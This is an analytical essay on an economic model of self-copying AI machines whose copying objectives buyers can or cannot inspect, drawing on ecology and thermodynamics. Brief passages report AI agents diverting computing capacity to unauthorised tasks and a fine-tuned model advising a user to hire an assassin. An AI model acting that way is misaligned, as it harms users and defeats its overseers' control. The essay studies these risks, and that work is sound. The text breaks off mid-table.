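# Market selection among self-copying machines whose objectives can or cannot be inspected

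## Self-copying machines, a fixed energy supply and market prices

Some economists, computer scientists and philosophers have begun to treat artificial intelligence as a population, much as biologists treat a species. If machines build machines, and each new machine carries its builder's program, then the programs that lead to the most copies become the most common, whatever the first programmers intended. But machines need energy, and in a market economy people supply that energy. People also buy the machines and what they produce, and can refuse to pay. The question is whether the machines that survive this competition will be those that serve people or those that multiply fastest.

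Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition favours selfish AI systems. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, doubt it. They argue that the people doing the selecting in a market look ahead and can choose docile, obedient machines, so even a ruthless market need not produce selfish ones. They grant that superintelligent systems which went feral and reproduced without supervision could pose a grave danger. Their argument for the market depends on buyers being able to tell a docile machine from a selfish one. The economists Jeffrey Ely and Balazs Szentes (2024) vary this condition in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*. They describe an economy in which machines work for firms, firms sell to consumers, and machines never fight people for anything. The cases differ only in how much buyers can find out about a machine's program.

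The paper has circulated for about three years, apparently without being published in a journal. The economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted its abstract in October 2023, in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and the draft containing the proofs is dated 25 January 2024. Ely presented the work at Oxford on 18 June 2025 with almost the same abstract, according to the University of Oxford's notice *Atkinson Memorial Lecture 2025* (2025). Pinter (2026), in the Bank for International Settlements paper *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, cites it with the year 2025, which may mean there is a newer version. However, it is not listed in Northwestern University's *Faculty Publications 2026* (2026), which includes several other papers by Ely, or among the publications on HKU Business School's page *Balazs SZENTES*. The proofs are short enough to check by hand.

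### Hardware, electricity and goods

The economy has two inputs, hardware and electricity. H units of hardware and E units of electricity yield F(H,E) units of output, and this output can become either new hardware or goods, meaning things that people consume, at a rate of one for one. Returns to scale are constant: twice the hardware with twice the electricity gives twice the output. More of one input alone gives diminishing returns. (The draft has "strictly concave", which no constant-returns function can be when both inputs grow together, but the proofs need only diminishing returns to each input separately.)

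Electricity never exceeds 1 unit per generation. Ely and Szentes justify this limit by the scarcity of natural resources, and it makes the machines compete with one another. Hardware lasts one generation, so a stock of H machines must produce H units of new hardware to maintain its size. That leaves F(H,1) − H for people. People own the electricity and the firms, and they spend the income from both on goods. The model otherwise assumes only that people prefer more goods to fewer, and it does not depend on how goods are distributed among them.

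Because returns to scale are constant, we can do all the accounting per machine. A machine that gets e units of electricity produces f(e) = F(1,e), and a firm can represent a single unit of hardware. Output per machine has a finite upper limit, which must be greater than 1 because otherwise no machine could do more than replace itself.

Ely and Szentes leave f general. A concrete function makes the results easier to follow:

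f(e) = 4e / (1 + e)

A machine with 1 unit of electricity yields 2 units of output, and one with 2 units yields about 2.67. Its output stays below 4 however much electricity it gets. If H machines share the economy's single unit of electricity, they yield 4H/(1 + H) in total.

| Machines | Electricity per machine | Output per machine | Total output | Output needed for replacement | Goods for people |
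|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The efficient outcome, the allocation that gives people the most goods the energy supply allows, has a single machine. Total output is then 2, of which half replaces the machine and people consume the other half. (The units can be rescaled so that one machine stands for any large number.) Adding machines raises total output further, but replacing the additional machines takes more output than they add. At 3 machines, each has a third of a unit of electricity and makes exactly one replacement for itself, which leaves no goods for people. This is the machines-only outcome, in which all the economy's energy goes into machines. No larger stock of machines can sustain itself.

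Ely and Szentes require the marginal product of an input to become infinite as its quantity falls to zero, but this function's marginal product rises only to 4. Their condition guarantees that at least some hardware is worth having. That is still true here, because the first small amount of hardware adds output at a rate of 4 per unit and costs 1 per unit.

The first objection to the model concerned its assumption of constant returns. The blogger at Marginal Revolution suggested relaxing it, because rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing. But costs already rise in this economy because the supply of electricity is fixed. A second machine adds 0.67 to total output and a third adds 0.33, while each machine costs a full unit. Assuming constant returns excludes only a further penalty on size itself. Adding a cost that rises with the number of copies a single machine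 makes would slow a machine that makes three copies of itself far more than one that makes 1.01, so the objection is much weaker if small departures are the main concern.

### The benchmark in which people choose the split

Suppose first that people decide everything, including how each firm divides its output between hardware and goods. A firm buys one unit of hardware at price p and e units of electricity at price w. It makes h units of new hardware and sells the remainder as goods, at a price of 1. Its profit is

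[f(e) − h] + ph − p − we

Firms take the prices as given. A competitive (or Walrasian) equilibrium is a set of prices at which every market clears and no firm can earn a profit by changing its plan. For the hardware market to clear, firms must make one unit each on average, since each uses up one. For the electricity market to clear, the firms' purchases must add up to 1.

Ely and Szentes show that the price of hardware, p, must equal 1 by ruling out every other price. If p were below 1, every firm would make only goods and the next generation would have no machines. If p were above 1, every firm would make only hardware, and the market would clear only if each made exactly one unit. Each firm would then earn just the price of its machine, so it would lose money unless electricity were free. But if electricity were free, a firm could profit by using more of it to make more than one unit.

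At p = 1 the split no longer affects profit, which shrinks to f(e) − 1 − we. A firm draws electricity up to the point where a little more adds exactly its own price to output, so w = f′(e). New firms enter while profit is positive and leave while it is negative, which brings profit to zero:

f(e) − e f′(e) = 1

Under constant returns, the left-hand side equals the marginal product of hardware, which is the increase in total output from one more machine when the electricity supply is fixed. Each machine costs one unit of output, so the economy adds machines until the last one just covers its cost. A planner maximising F(H,1) − H would choose the same number of machines.

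In the running example, the zero-profit condition becomes 4e²/(1 + e)² = 1, which gives e = 1 and w = 1. Both prices are 1. A firm sells 2 units of output, pays 1 for its machine and 1 for its electricity, and breaks even. Firms entering and leaving the market keep the price of electricity at 1. At w = 0.5, each firm would use about 1.83 units of electricity and make a profit of 0.67, and new firms would bid the price up. At w = 2, each firm would lose about 0.66 even at its best scale, and firms would close until the price came down.

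This equilibrium is efficient by the first welfare theorem, the result in economics that a competitive equilibrium leaves no way to make one person better off without making another worse off. We can prove it here by considering any other plan that stays within the electricity supply and replaces its own hardware. At the equilibrium prices, the plan's profit is the value of its goods minus its electricity bill, because the hardware it buys and the hardware it makes cancel out. No plan makes a positive profit at those prices, so its goods are worth at most what its electricity costs. It uses at most 1 unit of electricity, at a price of 1, so it gives people at most 1 unit of goods, which the equilibrium already provides.

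This argument does not require anyone to care about consumers, and it does not require human workers. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) revisits a theorem of the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich for an economy with no people in production or management. Production rates are optimal, to a first approximation, exactly when the intermediate products can be given prices at which every process in use breaks even and no idle process would earn a profit. The running example meets this condition, since a machine breaks even on 1 unit of electricity but would lose a third of a unit of output on 2 units and a sixth on half a unit. McAllester presents this as a static condition and leaves open whether the procedure that adjusts production over time would stay in line with what people buy.

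The efficient outcome in the benchmark depends on someone being able to switch a firm from making hardware to making goods. At p = 1, firms earn the same from either, so a firm that made 2 units of hardware and no goods would break even like the others. This does not matter when people are in charge, because if too many firms made hardware, its price would fall below 1 and they would switch to goods the same day.

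### When a program chooses the split

Ely and Szentes then take this one decision away from people. They define a machine as a unit of hardware together with the program that runs it. The program specifies only the copying target h, the number of copies the machine makes before it makes anything for people. A machine that receives e units of electricity can produce f(e) units of output. It makes h copies, or f(e) copies if f(e) is less than h, and the remaining output becomes goods. It installs its own program on every unit of hardware it builds.

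With 1 unit of electricity, a machine with a copying target of 1 makes one copy and 1 unit of goods. With the same amount, a machine with a target of 1.5 makes 1.5 copies, averaged over many such machines, and half a unit of goods. A machine with a target of 4, the ceiling on output, would never make goods, however much electricity it had. Every machine with a target above 1 is self-promoting, because one copy is enough to replace it.

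Firms still decide how much electricity a machine gets and can unplug it, which the two economists call a best-case assumption for humans. The economists also offer a looser reading of replication than robots that build robots. They regard it as a stylised picture of any automated production that promotes the spread of the AI behind it, and note that AI already helps to train AI.

The copying target is a machine's "objective" only in the sense that it is a fixed rule for dividing output. The machine has no desires or plans. The draft opens with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a single powerful agent that pursues its goal by turning all the world's resources into paperclips. In the model, the danger comes instead from small errors in copying software. Such an error produces a program with a slightly different number in it, and that number affects how fast the program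 multiplies. A suggestion on Marginal Revolution that people might offer the machines a well-designed contract would not work in this model, because contracts work by rewarding an agent that wants something.

In Pinter's model, an AI agent values both its firm's profit and its score on some unauthorised task, and it divides computing capacity between the two in response to prices. When agents divert capacity, firms have less use for workers, wages fall, and the remaining useful AI work earns more at the margin, which gives each agent a reason to divert less. Prices change the agent's behaviour while its objective stays the same. In Ely and Szentes's economy, a given machine's behaviour responds only to its power supply, so a price can only change how much electricity a firm is willing to give the machine and, through that, how many descendants it has.

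More sophisticated programs could vary the split with prices or with the electricity received. Ely and Szentes expect their main results to hold for such programs, because a larger set of programs only gives a machine more ways to spread. That reasoning is sound for claims that an outcome is unstable, but claims that an outcome is stable would need to be checked again, since more possible intruders can only make stability harder to achieve.

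### Invaders and stability

To determine which machines survive, Ely and Szentes borrow a test from evolutionary biology. The test starts from a competitive equilibrium in which all machines run the same program. It then introduces an invader, a variant with a different copying target, in numbers too small to move prices or average behaviour. The invader spreads if its growth factor, the number of descendants per machine per generation, exceeds that of the incumbent machines. The incumbents always have a growth factor of 1, because the hardware market would not clear if they did more or less than replace themselves. An outcome is evolutionarily stable if no invader can spread. An invader with a growth factor of exactly 1 stays negligible and does not count against stability.

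If buyers treat an invader's offspring differently from the invader itself, each generation may leave a different number of copies, so the proofs use bounds on the growth factor. An outcome is unstable if some invader's growth factor stays above 1 even under the least favourable assumptions, and stable if every invader's growth factor stays at or below 1 even under the most favourable ones.

Suppose one machine with a target of 1.5 enters the efficient outcome of the running example. If its owner gives it 1 unit of electricity, like every other machine, its growth factor is 1.5 and it has about 58 descendants after ten generations. With a third of a unit, it only replaces itself. With a fifth, it leaves two thirds of a copy, and its line dies out. Firms can therefore stop it from spreading by giving it a third of a unit or less, but whether they have a reason to do so depends on what buyers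 can see. Ely and Szentes find that the efficient outcome can be stable when buyers can read every program, but that only the machines-only outcome is stable when buyers can read none or must rely on a noisy record of output.

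## Copiers that take energy without paying for it

Firms can stop a self-promoting machine because they decide how much electricity it gets. Suppose instead that there are no firms or prices, nobody owns the machines or the electricity, and every machine draws power from a common supply. Boudry and Friederich had something like this in mind when they conceded that feral AI systems could be dangerous. Ecologists have studied the same kind of competition for about a century, mostly in microbes, and their results show which traits selection favors when energy is scarce and nobody allocates it.

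### The machine that can live on the least

In the running example, a machine with e units of electricity produces 4e/(1 + e) units of output. Suppose each machine turns all its output into copies, and the machines share the economy's single unit of electricity equally. The first machine gets the whole unit and makes 2 copies. Each of these gets half a unit and makes 1.33 copies, for a total of 2.67. The next two generations have 2.91 and 2.98 machines. The number approaches 3 because a machine with a third of a unit, its break-even energy, makes exactly one copy.

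A rival that makes only 3e/(1 + e) copies breaks even at half a unit of energy, so by itself it would settle at 2 machines. Among three machines of the first type, it gets a third of a unit and makes 0.75 copies, and after ten generations less than 6% of its line is left. If a few machines of the first type instead enter a population of rivals, they get half a unit each, make 1.33 copies and multiply until each machine gets too little electricity for the rivals to replace themselves.

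That rival is worse at every level of electricity, so its defeat is no surprise. A better test is a machine that is faster when electricity is plentiful. One that produces 10e/(4 + e) makes 3.33 copies from 2 units, against 2.67 for the first type, but it needs 0.44 units to break even. If both types start with a tenth of a machine (one machine can stand for any large number), their numbers develop as follows:

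| Generation | Electricity per machine | First type (breaks even at 0.33) | Fast type (breaks even at 0.44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.97 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 1.32 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 2.15 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 2.91 | 0.06 |

The fast type is ahead for four generations and then disappears. Once a population has grown until its members only just replace themselves, any type that needs more energy than they do to break even makes less than one copy per machine, and any type that needs less makes more than one. How fast a type copies at other levels of electricity no longer matters.

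Ecologists call this competitive exclusion. *A new proof of the competitive exclusion principle in the chemostat* (2017) treats the standard case of microbes in a chemostat, a vessel that nutrient enters at a steady rate while the mixture drains away. The drain removes all species at the same rate D, and species i grows at a rate μᵢ(s) that depends on the nutrient concentration s, so its quantity xᵢ changes according to

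dxᵢ/dt = [μᵢ(s) − D] xᵢ

The break-even concentration of species i is the value of s at which μᵢ(s) = D. If every species has a different break-even concentration, only the one with the lowest survives, provided the inflow is rich enough to support it. In the machine economy, hardware wears out after one generation, which takes the place of the drain.

The ecologist David Tilman built a theory of competition on this quantity, which ecologists write as R*. The R* rule states that the species that can survive on the lowest level of the limiting resource excludes the others, so it can predict a winner from measurements on each species alone. Below 20 °C, the freshwater alga *Asterionella formosa* can live on less silicate than *Synedra ulna*, and it wins when the two grow together. Above 20 °C, *S. ulna* needs less silicate and wins. Macmillan's *Competition for a limiting resource* summarises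 an older and simpler experiment from the 1930s, in which the Russian ecologist Georgy Gause grew two species of the single-celled *Paramecium*. Both grew to large numbers separately, but together *P. aurelia* flourished and *P. caudatum* died out.

Ju and DeAngelis (2008) point out in *The R\*, rule and energy flux in a plant-nutrient ecosystem* that nearly all the support for the rule comes from microbes. They modelled trees that divide their energy among leaves, roots and wood while competing for nutrients and light. The winning trees had neither the lowest R* nor the highest energy intake. In a later model, *Nutrient fluxes at the landscape level and the R\*, rule* (Ju and DeAngelis, 2010), nutrients flowed across a landscape, and the best competitors raised the local nutrient concentration as far as possible instead of lowering it. Microbes are puzzling too, because in theory no more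 species should coexist than there are limiting resources, yet Tilman recalls that most lakes contain many times more species of algae than limiting nutrients.

The running example has only one limiting resource, so the puzzle does not arise. But the example assumed equal shares, and without owners nothing enforces them. Suppose the rival that needs half a unit of electricity can draw twice as much as any machine of the first type. Among three machines of the first type, it gets two thirds of a unit, makes 1.2 copies and spreads. Once it has taken over, two rivals share the supply, and a machine of the first type gets a quarter of a unit and makes only 0.8 copies. The rival wins despite needing more energy because it can take more. The R* rule therefore applies to machines that draw on a common pool on equal terms. Where machines can crowd each other out, the ability to take energy also matters.

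### Goods as a handicap

The rival that produces 3e/(1 + e) could also be a machine of the first type that gives people a quarter of its output. It would have the same number of copies left and die out just as fast, because making goods for people has the same effect in this competition as wasting output. A machine that gives away less still dies out, but more slowly. If it gives people a tenth of its output, it makes 0.9 copies on a third of a unit, which leaves 35% of its line after ten generations and about half a percent after fifty.

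Ely and Szentes's machines fare differently because they make their copies before any goods. The efficient outcome has one machine, with a copying target of 1. If a tiny number of machines with a target of 4, which never make goods, are added, they multiply until there are 3 machines in all, which is the machines-only outcome. The original machine's line survives because it can still replace itself, but it has nothing left over for people.

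Even this survival depends on a steady electricity supply. If the supply halves for one generation, every machine gets a sixth of a unit and makes 0.57 copies, whatever its target. When the supply returns, only the machines with a target of 4 make up their losses, because those with a target of 1 never make more than one copy. Three such shortages, with time to recover between them, would cut the original line to about 19% of its size.

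### Lotka's principle and unused energy

So far the machines have used all the available electricity. In *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution*, the American biophysicist Alfred Lotka (1922) focused on what happens while some energy remains untapped. Following the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, he argued that organisms compete for available energy. An organism that can tap an unused source gains an advantage without taking anything from its competitors, and as it spreads, more energy flows through living things. Lotka concluded that natural selection tends to make this total flow as large as the constraints allow, as long as unused energy and suitable matter remain. The flow can increase through more organisms or faster turnover. For example, if farmers could double the growth rate of their crops and harvest twice a year, the same quantity of plants standing in the fields would feed twice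 as many people.

Suppose one of the three machines in the running example can put 0.2 units of its output into a solar panel that only it can use. If the panel supplies another 0.1 units of electricity, the machine's output rises from 1 to 1.21. That leaves 1.01 for copies, and machines with the panel slowly spread. A panel that supplied only 0.05 units would leave 0.91, and machines with it would die out. Ely and Szentes rule out such additions by fixing the supply of electricity. If machines could build their own power plants, more than three machines could exist, but once the good sites ran out, each machine would again have just enough output to replace itself and its equipment.

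Where the supply is limited, Lotka expected the most economical organism to win, which agrees with the R* rule. He also distinguished selection from evolution. Selection can only work on the types that arise, and he thought that types able to increase the energy flow would probably, though not certainly, appear sooner or later. He did not say exactly what counts as a constraint.

In 1955 Howard Odum and Richard Pinkerton extended Lotka's principle from organisms to whole systems, which they expected to settle at the efficiency that gives the most power. Bettencourt argues in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution* that the principle must be true because it follows from the laws of physics, since living things need available energy and those that harvest more of it can sustain larger numbers. Sciubba (2011) is more critical in *What did Lotka really say?*. He stresses that Lotka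 meant energy available to do work, rather than energy in general, and finds that the principle can be restated in terms of modern theories of entropy production only under strict extra conditions.

Bettencourt's second step, that harvesting more energy sustains larger numbers, also holds only if the organism uses energy about as well as its competitors do. When the supply is fixed and fully used, we cannot predict from total energy flow which type will win, because one unit of electricity can run either three machines of the first type or two of the rival.

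### Engines that share a source of heat

Whether the source runs down also matters. Babajanyan, Koonin and Allahverdyan (2022), in *Thermodynamic selection*, model competing organisms as heat engines, which take heat from a hot source, turn part of it into work and pass the rest to something colder. An engine's efficiency, η, is the fraction of the heat that becomes work, and its power is the work it does per unit of time. If ϑ is the cold temperature divided by the hot one, efficiency cannot exceed 1 − ϑ, the Carnot limit. Power is proportional to

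η(1 − ϑ − η)

When the cold temperature is half the hot one, the efficiency limit is 50%. An engine at that limit runs infinitely slowly, so it produces no power. Power is greatest at 25% efficiency. An engine with 40% efficiency draws 40% as much heat as the most powerful one and does 64% as much work. The model uses work as a stand-in for fitness, but the engines do not multiply, and the model does not specify what an organism would spend the work on.

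In the first version, the source never cools but supplies a fixed flow of heat, as the sun does to a patch of forest. Suppose this flow covers 80% of what two identical engines need to run at full power. If they share it equally, both run at 60% of the Carnot limit, above the 50% that gives the most power. If the first engine takes all the heat it needs for full power, the second has to run at 70% of the limit and does 84% as much work as the first. Competition for a fixed flow therefore raises efficiency. The paper compares the second engine to a plant invading an established canopy, and notes that successful invaders such as Chinese privet tend to have larger leaf area and higher efficiency.

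In the second version, the engines cool the source as they use it. An engine built for high efficiency needs a large temperature difference and stops early, while a less efficient one keeps running and uses what is left. With the same starting temperatures as before, a single engine would get the most total work at an efficiency of about 29%. When there are two engines, and each one's efficiency is set to get it the most work given the other's, the efficiencies keep cycling between about 15% and 18%. If both run at 16%, each gets about a quarter less work than if both ran at 29%. Babajanyan and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off.

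They also consider engines that adjust as the source cools, each keeping its efficiency at a fixed fraction α of the current Carnot limit. Each engine's total work is then proportional to its α(1 − α) divided by one minus the average α of the two engines. Two engines at α = 0.9 do 0.9 units of work each. If one switches to 0.5, it does 0.83 units and the other does 0.3. The switch reduces the engine's own total, but an invader spreads by growing faster than the incumbents, even if everyone grows more slowly than before. In this comparison, the engine closer to α = 0.5, the setting for maximum power, always does more work.

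Cells face a similar trade-off when they make ATP, the molecule they use to store energy. Respiration gets 18 times as much ATP from glucose as fermentation does, but fermentation can be 100 times faster. Yeasts and tumour cells that compete for glucose often use fermentation. Babajanyan and colleagues suggest that respiration prevails in multicellular organisms because the organism controls how its cells share resources, and that tumour cells may switch to fermentation when this control fails.

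The machine economy resembles the first version because a new unit of electricity arrives in every generation. Machines that ran on a stock of fuel would be closer to the second. The fast machine in the table would do much better there if the fuel ran out while it was still ahead.

### Why inspection makes no difference

None of these results depends on what anyone knows about the competitors. If every machine had its copying target printed on its casing, people could see which machines would leave them something and which would put everything into copies. But a machine with a target of 4 would still draw its share of the electricity and make as many copies as before. The printed target could affect which machines survive only if someone who read it could also cut off the power.

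## Machines whose programs buyers can read

In a market economy, a firm can cut off power to a machine it owns, but the firm wants profit and doesn't care how fast machines multiply. Ely and Szentes therefore ask whether prices alone would lead a firm to cut off power to a self-promoting machine. In their transparent case, people can read every program and distinguish it from the others, but they cannot rewrite it. Each type of machine trades in its own market, so a machine with a copying target of 1.1 can have a different price from one with a target of 1.

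### What a firm earns from each type

Suppose a firm buys a machine with a copying target of h at price p and gives it enough electricity to meet the target. The copies run the same program and therefore also sell for p each. The firm's profit has the same parts as in the benchmark, except that the program now fixes h and each type has its own p:

f(e) − h + p(h − 1) − we

The firm buys one machine and sells h of them, so the machine's price affects its profit only through the difference, h − 1. With a target of 1, the firm gets back what it paid, whatever the price. A low price hurts a firm with a target of 1.1, which sells a tenth of a machine more than it buys, and helps one with a target of 0.9, which sells a tenth less.

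We can rearrange the formula to show how large the damage is:

[f(e) − 1 − we] − (1 − p)(h − 1)

The part in square brackets is the benchmark firm's profit, which is at most zero at the benchmark's electricity price. The rest is the loss from making h − 1 extra machines worth p each instead of goods worth 1 each. In the running example, a firm that buys a 1.1 machine for 0.5 loses at least 0.05. If it gives the machine too little electricity to reach the target, it has no goods to sell and still makes a loss. So at any price below 1, the 1.1 machine is not worth buying, however much electricity the firm gives it.

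A firm that already has such a machine faces a different choice, because switching it off would not recover the purchase price. The table assumes that the firm can sell copies for the price it paid.

| Price of the 1.1 machine | Profit with 1 unit of electricity | Profit if switched off | Copies made under the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | −1.00 | 1.1 |
| 0.50 | −0.05 | −0.50 | 1.1 |
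| 0.10 | −0.09 | −0.10 | 1.1 |
| 0.05 | −0.095 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |

A moderate discount deters buyers but gives an owner no reason to switch the machine off. An owner will switch off a machine with a target of 1.1 only if its price falls below 1/11, or about 0.09, of an ordinary machine's. For any target h slightly above 1, the threshold is 1 − 1/h, so a machine with a target of 1.01 must be worth less than a hundredth of an ordinary one. Smaller departures from 1 require deeper discounts because a nearly correct machine costs its owner almost nothing to run, while its copies still bring in money.

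The price of a 1.1 machine cannot hold steady between 0 and 1 while any are for sale, because nobody wants to buy one at such a price. Sellers have to cut the price to 0 before anyone will take one. Its copies are then worthless too. The machine yields 0.9 units of goods from 1 unit of electricity, which costs 1, so its owner leaves it off and its line ends.

When buyers can read the machines' programs, nobody has to destroy a mutant machine. Its owner stops paying for electricity because the machine doesn't earn enough to cover the bill. The blogger at Marginal Revolution, however, understood the draft as giving people only one strategy, destroying any mutant they detect.

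### Why every equilibrium is efficient

Unlike in the benchmark, a competitive equilibrium of this economy must include a price for every type of machine, even types that nobody makes, and these prices must leave no firm able to profit by buying an absent type. Ely and Szentes prove in their Proposition 2 that such an equilibrium exists and that every such equilibrium is efficient.

The first step is to show that the machines in use must have a copying target of 1. Each machine has to make exactly one copy. A machine with a higher target would stop at one copy only because it had run out of electricity, so it would make no goods. Its owner would recover only the price of the machine, and so could break even only if electricity were free. But with free electricity, a firm could buy a machine with a target of 1, run it on plenty of electricity, recover the purchase price by selling the copy,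 and sell the rest of the output as goods. The firm would profit whatever the price of that machine, because it would buy the machine and sell the copy at the same price. The machines-only outcome is therefore not an equilibrium when buyers can ask for a particular program.

The machines in use must also make some goods, since otherwise the same argument applies. A firm's profit is then f(e) − 1 − we, as in the benchmark, so the price of electricity and the number of machines are also the same.

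To complete the proof, Ely and Szentes need prices for the absent types that give nobody a reason to choose those types. They set every price to 1. A firm with a machine of any type then earns at most zero, which is what a benchmark firm could earn by choosing the split itself.

Many other sets of prices would do equally well. A machine with a target above 1 can have any price from 0 to 1, and one with a target below 1 can have any price of at least 1. (The proposition also gives a price of 1 for the machine in use, but the proof doesn't establish this, and the price makes no difference to the firm's profit.)

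The same freedom exists in other markets where every quality has its own price. *Existence, uniqueness and efficiency of equilibrium in hedonic markets with multidimensional types* (Ekeland, 2008) studies a market in which each person buys or sells at most one unit of a good that comes in many qualities. Ekeland found that equilibria are efficient and that traded qualities have definite prices, but that an untraded quality can have any price within a range that attracts neither buyers nor sellers. This makes no difference in his market, because untraded qualities stay untraded, but in the machine economy a copying error can put an absent type on the market, and what happens next depends on its price.

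### The same goods at stable and unstable prices

Theorem 1 of the draft is that some competitive equilibria are evolutionarily stable. To prove it, Ely and Szentes give every machine with a target above 1 a price of 0 and every other machine a price of 1. Machines with a target of 1 or less can never outgrow the incumbents, so only those with higher targets matter. If a firm let one of these make more than one copy, the copies would sell for nothing and the goods would amount to less than f(e) − 1. The firm would make a loss after paying for electricity, when it could have switched the machine off for free. It therefore never lets the machine make more than one copy, so no invader spreads.

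The proof stops there, but a stronger conclusion follows. At the equilibrium price of electricity, f(e) − we is at most 1. If the machine reaches its target of h, its goods are therefore worth at most 1 − h after the electricity bill, and 1 − h is negative. If it doesn't reach its target, it makes no goods. The firm therefore gives it no electricity, so it makes no copies.

At the prices in Proposition 2, every machine costs 1. People still get 1 unit of goods, and the equilibrium is still efficient. But a firm with a 1.1 machine gives it 1 unit of electricity, sells 1.1 copies and 0.9 units of goods, and breaks even like everyone else. The machine's line grows by 10 per cent a generation, so after fifty generations it has about 117 descendants. Buyers can read the program, but nobody loses money by ignoring it. Ely and Szentes point out just before Theorem 1 that any machine with a target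 above 1 would invade this equilibrium.

Transparency therefore allows a stable efficient outcome but does not guarantee one. In its short account of the paper, the survey chapter *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) correctly explains that the price system fails when buyers cannot perfectly distinguish fast-multiplying mutants from well-functioning machines, but this does not imply that the price system succeeds whenever they can. In their introduction, Ely and Szentes describe market forces as driving down the prices of self-promoting machines, but their theorem does not show this, and nothing in their definition of equilibrium lowers those prices.

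The welfare theorem cannot close this gap, because when the invader first appears, people get the same amount of goods at both sets of prices.

### Whether the price would fall

The theorem shows that suitable prices exist. To find out whether a market would arrive at them, we need to know what buyers expect. A firm that buys a 1.1 machine today sells the copies later, possibly at a different price, p′. In the running example, the most it should pay is

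1.1p′ − 0.1

or nothing, if this is negative. If it expects the copies to sell for 1, the machine is worth 1. If it expects 0.5, the machine is worth 0.45 and still worth running. If it expects the copies to be worthless, so is the machine. Each expectation gives buyers a reason to act in a way that helps to confirm it, and reading the program more carefully would not tell them which expectation to hold.

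Foresight helps, however. Buyers have reason to expect the machine's price to fall eventually, because a line of machines cannot keep growing by 10 per cent a generation on a limited supply of electricity. A small expected fall in the future greatly lowers the price today. If buyers were sure that the machine would be worth only 0.9 in 25 generations, and the price of electricity stayed at 1 until then, they would pay nothing for it now. Boudry and Friederich's claim that people in markets look ahead is somewhat persuasive here, but buyers would have to look very far ahead and trust later buyers to do the same.

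Economists also study price adjustment without foresight. *Tractable General Equilibrium* (2025) describes the standard version, tâtonnement, as if each good had one seller who, without consulting the other sellers, raises its price when demand exceeds supply and lowers it when supply exceeds demand. If a few 1.1 machines appear at a price of 0.99, nobody wants them and the price falls to 0. If they appear at 1.01, every firm can profit by buying one and selling the copies, so demand exceeds supply and the price rises, which makes the machine even more profitable. At exactly 1, the price has no tendency to rise or fall. The adjustment protects people if the price starts below 1 but makes matters worse if it starts above 1.

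In some models, trade leads to equilibrium without a central price-setter. In *Reaching an equilibrium of prices and holdings of goods* (2023), people who trade directly with one another always reach prices that everyone accepts. However, they trade goods they already hold, and none of the goods copies itself.

Insurance markets have a similar problem. If nobody buys a policy, there is no evidence of what it costs to provide, so its price can stay too high for anyone to want it. *Perfect Competition in Markets with Adverse Selection* (Azevedo and Gottlieb, 2017) excludes many such equilibria by requiring them to survive a small disturbance, in which a few customers who cost little to insure buy every available policy. Every policy then has customers whose costs help determine its price. A comparable test for the machine economy would suppose that copying errors keep a few machines of every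 type on sale. This would rule out any steady price between 0 and 1 for the 1.1 machine, but both 0 and 1 would pass. To select the stable equilibrium, the test would also have to include some reason for buyers to expect the price to fall.

It is also unclear how an economy that starts far from the efficient outcome would reach it. Proposition 2 excludes the machines-only outcome because firms would want machines with a target of 1. But if no such machines exist, people cannot create one, because they can only read programs. A copying error might produce one, and firms would gladly give it as much electricity as it could use, but it would make only one copy per generation, so it could never become common by its own copying. To fill the economy with such machines, people would need many copying errors of the right kind or the ability to install programs.

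### Telling programs apart and understanding them

Ely and Szentes describe transparency in two ways. In their introduction, it means that people "can precisely understand and predict the behavior of any AI system". In their formal model, they assume that buyers can perfectly distinguish programs and trade them in separate markets, although firms also know each machine's copying target when they decide how much electricity to buy. Distinguishing programs is much easier than understanding them, because a buyer can compare two programs character by character, or use a check that detects any change, without knowing what either does.

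Suppose buyers recognise the standard program and know its target is 1, but cannot interpret any other program. An unfamiliar program might have a target of 0.9 or 1.1. If buyers pay 1 for both, the 1.1 machine spreads. If they refuse everything unfamiliar, the 1.1 machine gets no electricity, and the 0.9 machine disappears a little sooner than it would have anyway. Refusing all unfamiliar programs is therefore enough to keep the efficient outcome stable. Refusal has no downside in this model because no program does better than the standard one.

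Outside the model, people change programs on purpose. A new program might keep the target of 1 but get 5 per cent more output from the same electricity, and buyers who refused every unfamiliar program would never benefit from it. To accept this program and reject the 1.1 machine, buyers need to know what each one will do.

With present AI systems, a buyer can see that a program has changed and still be unable to predict how it will behave. *An Economy of AI Agents* cites an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write code with security holes. The model then suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin, which it had not done before the training. Anyone with both versions could see that the files differed, but would not have known from the difference to expect this advice. The chapter also notes that AI agents lack the identity and registration systems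 that markets rely on for people and firms. A buyer who deals with an agent only through messages may not know which program is running.

Even buyers who understand programs well must distinguish between very similar targets. The efficient outcome is stable only if a machine with a target of 0.99 costs at least 1 and one with a target of 1.01 costs almost nothing. Buyers who could measure a target only to the nearest tenth would refuse the 1.1 machine and pay full price for the 1.01 machine, which would then spread by 1 per cent a generation.

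## Machines that buyers cannot tell apart

Buyers who cannot measure a machine's copying target even roughly accept every machine. Ely and Szentes call such machines black boxes. All machines sell at one price because nobody can tell them apart, and firms give every machine the amount of electricity that suits the usual kind. People may know which program most machines run, but they cannot recognise an exception or order a machine with a particular program.

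### Two equilibria

According to Proposition 3 of Ely and Szentes, this economy has only two kinds of competitive equilibrium. In the running example they look like this:

| | Efficient equilibrium | Machines-only equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Copying target | 1 | 4 |
| Number of machines | 1 | 3 |
| Electricity per machine | 1 | 0.33 |
| Price of electricity | 1 | 0 |
| Price of a machine | any | 0 |
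| Total output | 2 | 3 |
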